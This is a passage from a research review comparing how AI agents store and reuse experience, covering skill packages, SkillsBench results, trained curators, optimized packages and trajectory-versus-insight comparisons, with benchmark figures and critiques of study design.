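The plain agent did best with all three models, usually with fewer tokens. On simple office tasks, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6 percent. These results don't cover libraries that an agent builds in advance, as SkillWeaver does, where the effort of building them can be spread over many later tasks.

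They also don't prove that the stored experience was useless. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that running an agent with and without a library, regardless of cost, measures what the library adds as a package. An operator deciding whether to spend money on a library or on something else needs a comparison at a fixed budget.

### What a test of reuse has to measure

Accuracy alone can't show that a system has learned a library. A strong model can ignore a useless library and solve the problem anyway, while a weak one may fail with an excellent library. A better test measures four things:

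- how many stored tools the agent uses on tasks other than the ones that produced them, whether it calls, copies or adapts them;
- how well a plain agent does with the same total computation, including what the other system spends on creating and retrieving tools;
- how much performance falls when tools can't pass between tasks and everything else stays the same;
- how many of the tasks offer a chance of reuse.

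*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) measures the last of these. On average across its five fields, 69.5 percent of tasks need at least one core skill from an earlier task, so an agent that reuses nothing there has missed opportunities to reuse skills.

Reuse counts also need careful interpretation. In *LAGO* (2026), 79 to 86 percent of the procedures the agent ran came from its library, but the paper notes that this measures retrieval, not whether the content helped. In *SkillAny* (2026), the agent called a stored skill in 31 to 56 percent of its steps. *SkillCraft* (2026) reports up to 4.9 uses of a skill on hard tasks, which repeat the same operations more often. *Skill-Pro* (2026) has two reuse rates. One counts an item after a single use. The other requires use on a different task from the one where the agent learned the item, and only this rate would have exposed the problem with LEGO-Prover.

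Comparing runs in which an agent used its library with runs that had no library can also be misleading. Zhang imagines a library that has no effect on success and an agent that succeeds half the time. If the agent happens to consult the library only in runs that succeed, those runs will have a 100 percent success rate, compared with 50 percent for separate runs without the library.

### Libraries with better evidence of reuse

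Some theorem provers from 2026 do reuse what they store. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) responds directly to the findings on LEGO-Prover and shares an author, Xujie Si, with the paper that reported them. The system practices on 100 problems from one field. Between rounds, it groups similar lemmas, writes a more general lemma for each group, and drops the least-used lemmas. The library stays below 100 lemmas, small enough to fit in the prompt.

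On 154 new inequality problems, DreamProver produced 104 proofs, 71 of which used lemmas from its library. It used 35 of the library's 41 lemmas, 93 times in total. It proved only 55 of the problems without a library, and 61 with a larger library searched in the manner of LEGO-Prover. In number theory, it used only 29 of 75 lemmas, most of them once. The version without a library did not get the extra computation of the practice rounds.

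On artificial problems whose later theorems build on earlier ones, *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proved 19.8 percent with a growing library and 7.3 percent when the library was emptied before each problem. A second test used a fixed library of 5,546 proofs and allowed one attempt at each of 744 unfamiliar theorems. The model proved 49.5 percent with no examples, 49.6 percent with eight random proofs from the library, and 53.4 percent with the eight most relevant. Since random proofs did not help, the gain came from the content of the relevant ones. In 92 percent of the newly successful attempts, the proof did not copy any of the examples, which fits the idea of soft reuse.

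*VeriBase* (2026) reports reuse in software verification, where a model writes a program and proves that it is correct. Of 661 successful solutions, 173 explicitly cited a theorem from the library. For example, GLM 5.2 solved a problem about overlapping intervals in 213 seconds using theorems from an earlier task about the largest number of people in a waiting room. Without the library, it had run out of time on the same problem.

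*Lean Census* (2026) found many single-use parts in large AI-written libraries for the proof assistant Lean. In two of these libraries, at least half of the text belongs to definitions and theorems that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31 percent in Mathlib, the main library written by people. Most of these single-use items belong to chains of lemmas, each written to help prove the next.

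## Skill packages written by people and by agents: SkillsBench

Much of what agents reuse today comes as a skill package, a folder of instructions that can also contain code. People write most of these packages, but an agent can also write one from a task description alone or from records of its own runs. Experiments with SkillsBench, a benchmark for such packages, show that how a package is written matters.

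### The SKILL.md format

Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other companies' harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex, now load the same kind of package. The one required file is SKILL.md. It begins with a name and a short description, and instructions follow. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A package for the online shop might contain a script, `count_orders.py`, and this SKILL.md file:

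```
---
name: count-orders
description: Count orders in the shop's admin site by status and date.
---
1. Work out which date the question refers to.
2. If it is the date customers placed their orders, run
   scripts/count_orders.py with the status and the two dates.
3. If it is the date of cancellation, do not use the script.
   Open the history of each cancelled order instead.
```

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads a package in stages. At the start of a task, the agent sees only the name and description of each installed package. If one looks useful, it reads the full instructions, then opens or runs the other files as needed. This design, called progressive disclosure, keeps a large collection from filling the context, but the agent has to choose a package based on a sentence or two.

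Such a package lies between a strategy and an executable skill. It contains a script, which a developer can test as code, and instructions, which are advice. In the example, the instructions cover the question about cancellation dates that the function alone got wrong. But the package as a whole has no fixed inputs and outputs, so testing it requires running an agent with it, and the result depends on the model and the harness.

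Most packages are closer to strategies. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public packages, up from 37,000 in January 2026. Of the 767,430 they could download, 60 percent contained only a SKILL.md file.

### How SkillsBench tests a package

SkillsBench first appeared in February 2026. Its revised version has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with an instruction written by a person, files to work on, a reference solution, and tests that decide whether the agent has passed. The agent can't see the solution or the tests. It attempts each task both without skills and with packages supplied by the task's contributor, which Li and colleagues call curated skills. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task under each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

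If a package contained the answer, the benchmark would test copying, so contributors had to use packages from public repositories or their own earlier work. An automatic check rejected any package that included the task's file names, special constants or expected outputs, or commands copied from the reference solution. A reviewer then spent at least half an hour on each submission. The task instructions never mention a package, so the agent has to find it.

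Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Because a strong agent has less room to improve, the researchers also report the normalized gain,

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the rate with them. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness went from 46.8 to 66.5 percent, so g = 0.197 / 0.532 = 0.37, which means that the skills removed 37 percent of its failures. The average was 25.5 percent.

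The gain from skills also depended on the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 42.1 percent in OpenHands, another harness. The same packages added 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

Packages helped most when they supplied a specialist method. In one task, the agent has to identify measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, 1 of 54 runs succeeded. With a package that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and the functions for fitting it, 37 of 54 did. Natural science gained 28.8 points, while mathematics gained 9.7.

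On 13 tasks, agents did worse with skills. The largest drop was four runs out of 54, so chance may explain many of these cases. Li and colleagues conclude from the trajectories that some packages prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent could not debug. They also report that the longest packages added only 0.7 points. That figure comes from five tasks, which differ from those with shorter packages, so it doesn't establish that cutting a long package would help.

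The average gain probably overstates how much a typical package helps on a typical task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers chose packages from the top quarter by quality. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, add that the packages often fit their tasks too closely. For example, one task in an earlier version of the benchmark was to count days of flooding. One of its three packages explained how to download water levels, another gave the address of the flood thresholds, and the third contained code for counting the days. Together they came close to a complete solution, though none of them stated the answer.

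### Packages written before any attempt

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the packages themselves. In the first session, an agent read the instruction, inspected the files and wrote the packages. It had one existing package, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and was told not to solve the task. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only the new packages. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

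| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. But they wrote those skills from the task description, before any attempt, so they had no record of what works or fails. The result is therefore not evidence against packages that an agent draws from its past runs.

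Li and colleagues read a small set of trajectories, mostly from tasks with extreme differences, to find out what had gone wrong:

- The second agent often ignored the package. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, it never opened or mentioned one.
- Writing the package could use up the run. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task about exporting a 3D scene, the first agent solved the problem despite its orders, saved the result in a temporary folder, and was still writing the package when the log ended.
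- Some packages contained confident mistakes. One insisted that a scanned object's coordinates were in millimeters, and the second agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well.)
- The clearest success was a leak. The first agent had listed the exact components to repair and the elements that the tests would check, so its package amounted to an answer key.

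These reasons don't fully explain the result. An agent that ignores a package should do about as well as an agent without one, but the losses were largest in the two harnesses where agents usually ignored the packages. A few missing runs may account for up to three points of the loss with Gemini CLI.

The size of the harm also varies between experiments. Jiang and colleagues cite a loss of 1.3 points from the first version of SkillsBench, and Tao and colleagues found a loss of 2.6 points with GPT-6 Luna. Packages that agents write without experience consistently fail to help in these experiments. The losses of 8 to 11 points may depend on how Li and colleagues ran the test.

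### Packages drawn from runs

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues had agents write packages from past runs. An agent first attempted a set of training tasks. A second model, the extractor, read each trajectory separately and noted patterns of success and failure. It then merged the notes in groups until one set remained, and turned that set into a skill. The first agent then attempted new tasks of the same kind with the skill in its instructions.

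The study covered six agents, five extractors and five benchmarks, for 150 combinations in total. The skill improved the score in 112 of them, lowered it in 37, and made no difference in one. Scores fell most often on ALFWorld, in 14 of 30 combinations, although most of those losses were under three points. The largest gain was 14.7 points, for GPT-5.4 on spreadsheet tasks.

The extractor that produced that gain was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. On average, it was the best extractor for spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 was the strongest agent on the same tasks but the worst extractor, so doing a task well and explaining it well to an agent seem to be separate abilities.

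Huang and colleagues also varied the share of successful runs in the training data. Skills drawn only from failures were the worst on all three benchmarks they tried. The best mixture was mostly successes for spreadsheets and software, but mostly failures for ALFWorld, where a failed run often shows an action that the environment doesn't allow.

A model can't easily recognize a useful skill by reading it. GPT-5.4 read pairs of skills and picked the better one 46.4 percent of the time. When the true difference was five points or more, it usually preferred the worse skill, picking the better one only 15.8 percent of the time. In one pair, the better skill included a warning that some programs don't evaluate spreadsheet formulas and an instruction to store the computed values instead. The worse one contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

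The researchers derived three signs of a useful skill from such pairs: it explains how specific failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8 percent of the time with these criteria, but it was tested on the same pairs the criteria came from. Better evidence is that giving the criteria to the extractors improved the resulting skills in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. Asking the extractors instead for clarity, completeness and good structure lowered the average by 0.59 points.

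This may be part of why packages written without experience do badly. An agent that has never attempted a task can write clear, complete instructions, but it has to guess which failures to warn about.

### SkillOS: training the curator

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, the curator, to manage a collection of skills. A separate model, the executor, carries out the tasks, and its weights never change. The curator reads each trajectory and then adds, updates or deletes skills. Each skill is a single SKILL.md-style file without scripts.

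The difficulty is that the value of an edit becomes visible only later. The researchers therefore trained the curator on groups of related tasks. The collection starts empty, the executor works through the group G, and the curator edits the collection after every task. Its main reward is the executor's success rate on all tasks after the first:

r_task = (1 / (|G| − 1)) Σ yᵢ, for i = 2, …, |G|,

where yᵢ is 1 if task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a group of five, three successes among the last four tasks give a reward of 0.75. The full reward is

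r = r_task + r_call + 0.1 r_content + 0.05 r_short.

The added terms reward valid edits, skills that another model rates highly, and a short collection. For each group, the system tries several sequences of edits and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each of three executors solved. All results with a trained curator use the same one, Qwen3-8B, which was trained only with the smallest executor.

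| Curator | Qwen3-8B as executor | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 54.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1 | 59.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 50.7 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 61.2 | 68.6 | 80.2 |

The trained curator also did better than ReasoningBank, which reached 55.7, 61.4 and 71.4 percent. Gemini's skills helped Gemini nearly as much as the trained curator's did, but they barely helped the smallest executor. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model's skills may not suit a weaker model's abilities.

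As training went on, the curator added fewer skills and updated more old ones. In earlier experiments, repeated rewriting had damaged strategy notes. One difference is that this curator's training rewarded edits for their effect on later tasks. When the researchers trained it on random sequences instead of related tasks, the smallest executor solved 57.3 percent of tasks. The full system's results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs, so the gap between the two is only suggestive. SkillOS avoids retraining the agent that acts, but it still requires training the curator, which took about three days on 16 high-end processors for ALFWorld.

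### Skill∞: optimizing packages on the same benchmark

Skill∞, from October 2026, improves packages without training any weights. It starts with a package that identifies the task but gives only generic advice. An optimizing agent, which uses the same model as the agent that does the task, then repeats a cycle:

1. It runs the current package on training tasks and reads the trajectories to find the cause of any failures.
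2. It writes one or two revised packages, each with a prediction of what will improve and what result would prove the prediction wrong.
3. It evaluates them on validation tasks.
4. A separate agent reviews each revision and rejects any that changes nothing of substance or that the working agent never loads.
5. The optimizing agent picks a version to continue from, or stops. It may write four revisions in all.

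These steps are also written down in a skill package, which the optimizing agent revises using the same procedure. In one revision, it found that it had been accepting new versions that scored no better than the old ones and did not fix the original failure, so it added a rule to check for progress on that failure first.

Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness and five runs per task.

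| Package | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written before any attempt | 42.9 |
| Optimized by SkillEvolver, an earlier system | 54.5 |
| Optimized by Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9 |
| Written by people | 56.4 |
| Optimized by Skill∞ with its revised procedure | 60.7 |

The original procedure accounted for two-thirds of the gain over using no package, and revising it added 4.8 points. The comparison confirms that the poor result for self-written packages does not apply to packages that an agent improves from its runs.

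It is less informative about whether agents write better packages than people, because the optimizer received much more help. Besides the trajectories and test results, the optimizer could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions. For a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, the first package failed every test run. The optimizer then read the program that generated the correct answers, found its rule for assigning parts to groups, and put the rule into a script. The new package passed all five runs. SkillsBench rejects human-written packages that copy from a reference solution. How much the optimizer's access helped depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks, and Tao and colleagues do not describe how similar they are.

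The optimized packages did better in software engineering, by 65.7 to 47.1 percent, but people's packages still did better in cybersecurity, by 68.6 to 51.4, and in natural science, by 67.1 to 57.1. Experts may supply facts that an agent doesn't discover from its failures. Each optimization used about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them cached and therefore cheaper, so it makes sense only for a package that agents will use often.

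### Finding and loading the right package

Benchmarks usually provide suitable skill packages with each task. Liu and colleagues removed this help in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public packages. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated packages and orders to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
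| Curated packages, to load or not | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| A search of the collection, with the curated packages added | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| A search of the collection alone | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No packages | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Even when given the right packages, Claude loaded all of them in only 49 percent of runs. When the researchers mixed in irrelevant packages, this fell to 31 percent, and the pass rate fell to 43.5 percent. But loading packages is not enough. Kimi loaded at least one in 86 percent of runs, and telling it to load them all did not improve its score. Li and colleagues tested newer models and found that locating the packages supplied with a task was usually not the main problem.

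Searching for packages adds another source of error. The best method let the agent try several queries and inspect the results, but its top five results included only 65.5 percent of the curated packages. When the collection held nothing written for the task, Claude scored three points higher than with no packages, and the other two models scored slightly lower.

Adapting the packages to the task recovered some of the loss. The agent made a first attempt, judged which packages had helped, and combined the useful parts into a new one. When the collection included the curated packages, adaptation raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 percent but lowered Kimi's from 33.5 to 26.7. Without them, adaptation did not help Claude. On Terminal-Bench, Claude passed 57.7 percent of tasks with no packages, 61.4 with retrieved ones and 65.5 with adapted ones. Because adaptation involves a first attempt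 at the task, part of this gain may come from the extra work rather than from the package.

### Packages that a weaker agent cannot follow

Package authors often test with the strongest models, while operators run cheaper ones. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared strong and weak agents that used the same packages. In six of eight tests, the weak agent did worse with the package than without it. The trajectories showed that the strong agent inspected the files first and checked its result at the end, although the package's instructions didn't include either step. The weak agent skipped both steps, which may explain its worse results.

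The repair method turns a strong and a weak run of the same task into lists of labeled steps and compares them. It looks for steps that the weak agent omits, does carelessly or does out of order, then edits the package to correct these mistakes. After up to six rounds, it keeps the version that does best on separate validation tasks. The table shows results on SpreadsheetBench, where the method repaired Anthropic's own spreadsheet package.

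| Agent | No package | Original package | Adapted package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (strong) | 59.0 | 67.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |

The adapted package was better than none in all eight tests. The version adapted for GPT-5.4-mini also helped the strong agent. The weak agent had therefore exposed gaps in the original package that affected both agents.

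The weak model may also carry out some steps badly, as well as skipping others. Lan and colleagues measured the distance between each weak run and the strong one, from 0 for identical steps to 1 for nothing in common. With the original package, GPT-5.4-mini's average distance fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but its pass rate also fell. Skipped steps alone do not explain why it got worse results while following the strong agent's procedure more closely. More explicit instructions can correct some of the badly performed steps, but the researchers acknowledge that such instructions are unlikely to help when the weak model cannot perform a step.

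## The same experience stored in different forms

Traj-Bootstrap did well on ALFWorld by replaying past runs, and ReasoningBank did well on WebArena by using written lessons. Comparing them can't establish whether runs or lessons are better to store, because the systems also used different models, tasks and ways of judging success. Some experiments come closer to an answer by storing the same runs in more than one form. Their results disagree, partly because their test tasks differed in how closely they resembled the stored runs.

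### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The stored runs should be the same in every condition. Researchers can ensure this by collecting all the runs before converting the same set into each form. The ReasoningBank comparison doesn't meet this requirement, because each system learned from its own runs.

The model that produces the notes matters too. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini notes from different models' runs on coding tasks. Across three benchmarks, its single-attempt success rate was 51.5 percent without notes, 54.3 percent with notes from its own runs, 52.8 percent with notes from Qwen3-Coder's and 51.8 percent with notes from DeepSeek V3.2's. If researchers change both the form of the notes and the model that produces them, they could easily mistake one effect for the other.

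Retrieval is harder to keep the same across forms, because a stored trajectory usually includes a task description that a system can match directly to a new task, while a general lesson may not mention any task.

The amount of text is also difficult to equalize. Suppose a stored run in the online shop takes 12,000 tokens and a lesson from it takes 60. If the agent reads the same number of items in either form, say three, it gets 36,000 tokens of runs or 180 tokens of lessons. Matching the number of tokens instead would mean comparing three runs with 600 lessons. Each choice favors one form, so ideally a study would test both.

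Producing the items can also take extra model calls. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a system in which storing a raw history takes no extra calls, summarizing it takes one, and extracting facts during the run takes one per step. To isolate the effect of content, the paper also compares summaries and facts that the model writes from a complete trajectory, each in a single call.

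Finally, the comparison needs baselines. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends matching each run of an agent that has accumulated memory with a run of the same agent after a reset. It also distinguishes four conditions for a stored item to help: the system must preserve it, the agent must be able to reach it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the result. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for turning experience into explicit knowledge, but also calls for comparisons with agents that work directly from raw records.

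### Runs from other coding benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested four forms of storage on six coding benchmarks. GPT-5-mini first attempted the tasks, and a model judge labeled each run a success or a failure. The system then stored every run in four ways:

- A trajectory contains the task, the commands and their results, without the model's reasoning.
- A workflow contains a goal and the most important commands for reaching it.
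- A summary describes the task and what happened, and explains why the run succeeded or failed.
- An insight is a general lesson in ReasoningBank's format, with no mention of specific files.

For each new task, the agent read three items from the other five benchmarks. The system searched for trajectories by task description. For the other three forms, the model first wrote a short plan for the new task, and the system searched with that plan. Both the search method and the amount of text varied across the four forms.

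In the results table, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The last column instead gives the average success rate of single attempts. The task counts are calculated from the published rates.

| What the agent read | Solved (%) | Tasks solved, of 491 | Terminal-Bench 2, of 89 | ReplicationBench, of 90 | Single attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3 | 257 | 28 | 10 | 43.5 |
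| Trajectories | 53.4 | 262 | 24 | 11 | 43.8 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 264 | 31 | 10 | 44.9 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 268 | 33 | 12 | 45.1 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 275 | 32 | 17 | 45.4 |

The average success rate was higher for more abstract forms, but neighboring forms differed by only two to seven tasks out of 491. A success rate near 54 percent on that many tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Every condition used the same tasks, so the differences are somewhat more reliable than this standard error suggests, but they are still weak evidence for the order. Overall, agents solved 13 more tasks with insights than with trajectories. All of that lead came from Terminal-Bench 2 and ReplicationBench. On the other four benchmarks combined, agents solved one more task with trajectories.

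Trajectories lowered the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 31.5 to 27.0 percent, a loss of four tasks. For single attempts, the loss was only 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues also tested insights with DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, which gained 2.6 and 1.8 points, but they compared all four forms only with GPT-5-mini.

One of their examples shows how a trajectory can mislead. The agent retrieved a run about predicting house prices. It contained a Python script that used the option `sparse=False` and the error message that resulted because the installed library did not accept that option. According to Kim and colleagues, the agent followed the stored commands too literally and its own run ended in an error. An insight from the same benchmark, "adapt to library API changes", preserves the lesson of such an error without the faulty command.

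More abstract items can mislead too. In one case, an agent working on a C++ exercise retrieved a workflow for creating a single file of R code. It used the same method to overwrite the project's existing files without checking their structure. In another case, the insight was to check that the data and models exist before a long experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do only a short trial run, although the task required five fully trained models.

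Most of the useful insights were about how to work. GPT-5 examined the tasks that the agent solved only with insights and attributed just 5.5 percent of the gains to a specific algorithm or problem-solving method. More often, the insights led the agent to inspect the code first, test its changes or follow the required output format. For instance, advice from programming puzzles about writing quick tests helped it fix a problem in Django, a large web framework.

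To separate abstraction from format, Kim and colleagues had a model guess the original task from each insight. They then compared the 30 percent of insights that revealed the most about their tasks (the specific ones) with the 30 percent that revealed the least (the general ones). The success rate was 52.3 percent with the specific insights and 53.4 percent with the general ones. This test is better controlled than the comparison of formats, but the gap is only 1.1 points.

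### The same runs as workflow notes or skill packages

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. For each task they selected five of its runs, in mixtures ranging from five successes to five failures. They turned the same five runs into either workflow notes, which are cleaned-up records that keep the steps in order, or a skill package. The package was a SKILL.md file with conditions for use, steps, mistakes to avoid and a final check. The agent then attempted each task five times.

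The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the two extreme mixtures. Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent and benchmark | Nothing stored | Notes, 5 successes | Package, 5 successes | Notes, 5 failures | Package, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
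| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

Across all six mixtures, packages beat notes in 24 of 36 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in one. Nine of the losses involved either Gemini CLI on Terminal-Bench Pro or packages made only from failures. The difference ranged from 44 points in favor of packages to 18 points against them.

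Packages made only from failures did worse than no stored experience in all six rows. Failed runs can show what to avoid, but they may never show a method that works. Labeling each run as a success or failure for the model writing the packages also helped. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini CLI succeeded in 74.6 percent of attempts with packages made from three successes and two failures. Without the labels, the rate fell to 40.0 percent.

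In a closer analysis, Jiang and colleagues made 528 comparisons, each matching a run without stored experience, a run with notes and a run with a package. Packages beat notes by 6.06 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 11.36) and no stored experience by only 2.84 points (−2.27 to 7.95). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the comparisons were independent, when each of 88 tasks appears six times. The evidence that packages are better than notes is modest, and the evidence that they are better than no stored experience is weaker.

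The two conditions differed in delivery as well as form. The system put the workflow notes directly into the task instructions but left the package as a file for the agent to open. On 83 tasks with complete records, agents used about 522,000 tokens per task with packages and 426,000 with notes. Agents did better with packages on these tasks, by 69.6 to 64.8 percent, but a comparison at equal token use would have given the agent with notes 22 percent more tokens.

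On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini CLI succeeded in 79.2 percent of attempts with packages, compared with 59.2 percent with a short checklist about testing and 47.7 percent with a short plan written from the task description. Brevity alone therefore does not explain why packages worked.

### Steadier procedure rather than new facts

A model judge classified how each package affected its run in the matched comparisons. The package provided a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the result, in 65.7 percent of cases. It provided knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5 percent. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that insights seldom helped by supplying an algorithm.

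One task was to speed up a website without breaking it. Its checkout code needed a user's account, the site's settings and the user's profile, and it could request the profile only after receiving the account. With workflow notes, the agent wrote code that waited for both the account and the settings before requesting the profile. Checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. The package included advice to start each request as soon as the data it depended on arrived. With this advice, the agent wrote code that took about 712 milliseconds and passed. The advice is both a procedure and programming knowledge, so the exact percentages depend on how the judge separated the two.

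The two forms led to different failures. Agents ran out of time in 10.6 percent of runs with notes, 4.4 percent with packages and 1.7 percent with nothing stored. The notes kept more of the original exploration and failed attempts, which may have encouraged agents to repeat them. With packages, agents typically failed by misapplying or ignoring the advice, which happened in 10.0 percent of runs. Packages cut failures in setting up the software environment from 5.3 to 0.2 percent but barely reduced mistakes in algorithms.

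### The test repeated the original tasks

Each package was built from runs of the same task that the agent then attempted again, so the experiment measures how well five attempts at a task prepare an agent for a sixth. It does not show that packages help with new tasks, or that they generalize better than workflow notes.

The experiment also can't show whether packages are better than cases, because the workflow notes were already processed from the runs and no condition gave the agent a complete successful trajectory. Replay might have been hard to beat on an identical task, since most of the old details would still have been correct.

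### Larger collections and the right package

In a separate experiment on SkillsBench, Jiang and colleagues installed between 5 and 100 packages for the agent to choose from. The collection always included the packages that the benchmark's developers had supplied for the task. The researchers measured precision,

P = (number of the right packages the agent used) / (number of packages it used),

where using a package included just opening it. If an agent opened ten packages and one was right, P was 0.1.

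Average precision fell from 29.6 percent with 5 packages to 3.3 percent with 100, yet task success rose slightly, from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. In the largest collections, the agents still found between 54 and 74 percent of the right packages, but they also opened many others, some of which may have contained useful advice.

When the researchers instead searched by similarity and took only the top result, precision fell from 88.3 to 76.9 percent. It fell from 70.5 to 53.4 percent when the other packages closely resembled the right one. The similarity of the packages is therefore a greater problem for this kind of search than their number.

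### A procedure for the opposite goal

Similarity is most dangerous when a stored procedure does the opposite of what the new task requires. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from ScienceWorld, using Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory system, on tasks that involve finding a living thing. The same model solved these tasks without memory. With its memory, Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it exactly. The resulting penalty brought its score to −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

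Their own system, STRATA, labels each stored procedure with its operation and its object. It scores the match between a new task and a stored item as

s = 0.40 c + 0.25 p + 0.30 J + 0.05 w,

where c and p are cosines that compare the task with the item's content and purpose, J measures shared labels and w measures shared words. J is the number of labels in common divided by the number of different labels in total. "Heat the tin until it melts" has the labels *heat* and *tin*, and "cool the tin until it solidifies" has *cool* and *tin*. They share one label out of three, so J is 1/3 and adds 0.10 to the score instead of the 0.30 that identical labels would add.

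This lowers the score of the wrong procedure but may not keep it out of the results. STRATA therefore also links procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one, it also shows the other, with a warning not to confuse them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these links raised STRATA's average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. An agent without memory scored 80.6, so STRATA's memory didn't help there without the links. On WebArena, where opposite operations are rare, the links added only 1.8 points.

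The gain on ScienceWorld is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 23 tasks. Two tasks going from −100 to 100 would raise the average by 17.4 points. The researchers did not add the links to Hermes, so they did not show that links would have prevented its failure. They also supplied the pairs of opposites (heat and cool, create and delete) by hand, and neither pair obviously applies to finding a living thing.

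Zhu and colleagues say that concrete procedures are both more powerful and more dangerous than abstract advice, because an agent can carry them out directly. Their results support the claim about danger more clearly than the claim about power. ReasoningBank's abstract lessons did well in their tests, scoring 90.4 on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Results that favor trajectories

Two other studies compare how well trajectories and more abstract forms of experience work on new tasks. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, created 30 groups of tasks, each built around a common procedure. Agents learned from three tasks in a group, then attempted three harder ones. One harder task hid the need for the procedure inside a broader request, another included a tempting shortcut, and the third required combining several skills. Agents either read shortened trajectories from the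 same group or used skill packages drawn from their earlier runs.

Averaged over ten models, agents solved 37.6 percent of the harder tasks with stored trajectories and about 35 percent with nothing stored. With packages, they solved about 35 percent when the system considered an update after every learning task, but about 32 percent when it revised the packages only after failures. Trajectories therefore helped slightly, while packages did not help, even though the test tasks used the same procedures as the learning tasks.

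In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues had agents learn over ten rounds with different forms of memory, then tested them on new tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Trajectories beat stored strategies in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On average, agents solved 40.6 percent of tasks with no memory, 49.0 percent with strategies and 53.5 percent with trajectories. Storing both gave 49.3 percent, which was worse than storing trajectories alone. However, the agents in each condition learned from their own runs, so their experience was not identical.

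### What could explain the disagreement

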